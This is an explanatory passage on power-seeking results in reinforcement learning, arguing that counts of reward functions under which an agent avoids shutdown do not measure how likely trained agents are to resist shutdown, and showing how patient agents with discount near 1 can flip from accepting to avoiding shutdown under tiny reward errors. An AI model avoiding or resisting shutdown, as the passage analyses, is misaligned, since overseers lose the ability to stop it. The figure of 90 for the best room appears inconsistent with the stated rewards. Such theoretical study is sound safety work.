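Developers train an agent on the reward function they chose, not on a random member of its orbit. The permutations would matter if a small error in design or training could easily produce one, but a permutation often changes the rewards a lot. In the example with rewards of 100, 3, 2 and 1, swapping the 100 with the 3 changes each of them by 97. If every reward changes by at most 6, shutdown is still worth at least 94 and the best room at most 90. An agent's acceptance of shutdown can therefore be robust to moderate errors, even though the agent would avoid shutdown under three quarters of the reward functions in the orbit.

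*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) studies this general kind of stability, which an orbit count does not measure. A patient agent can be much less stable, because the nearer its discount factor γ is to 1, the smaller the reward error that can change its choice. Suppose γ is 0.999, shutdown gives a one-time reward of 1, and the rooms give no reward. If an error raises one room's reward to 0.002 per step, staying there is worth 2, and the agent no longer shuts down.

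The size of the majority also depends on how the reward is described. In Montezuma's Revenge, the same reward function can be written as four item weights or as a long list of rewards for individual screens, and the list gives a far larger guaranteed majority for leaving the first room. Training on that reward produces the same agents either way, so neither majority can be the probability that those agents leave the room.
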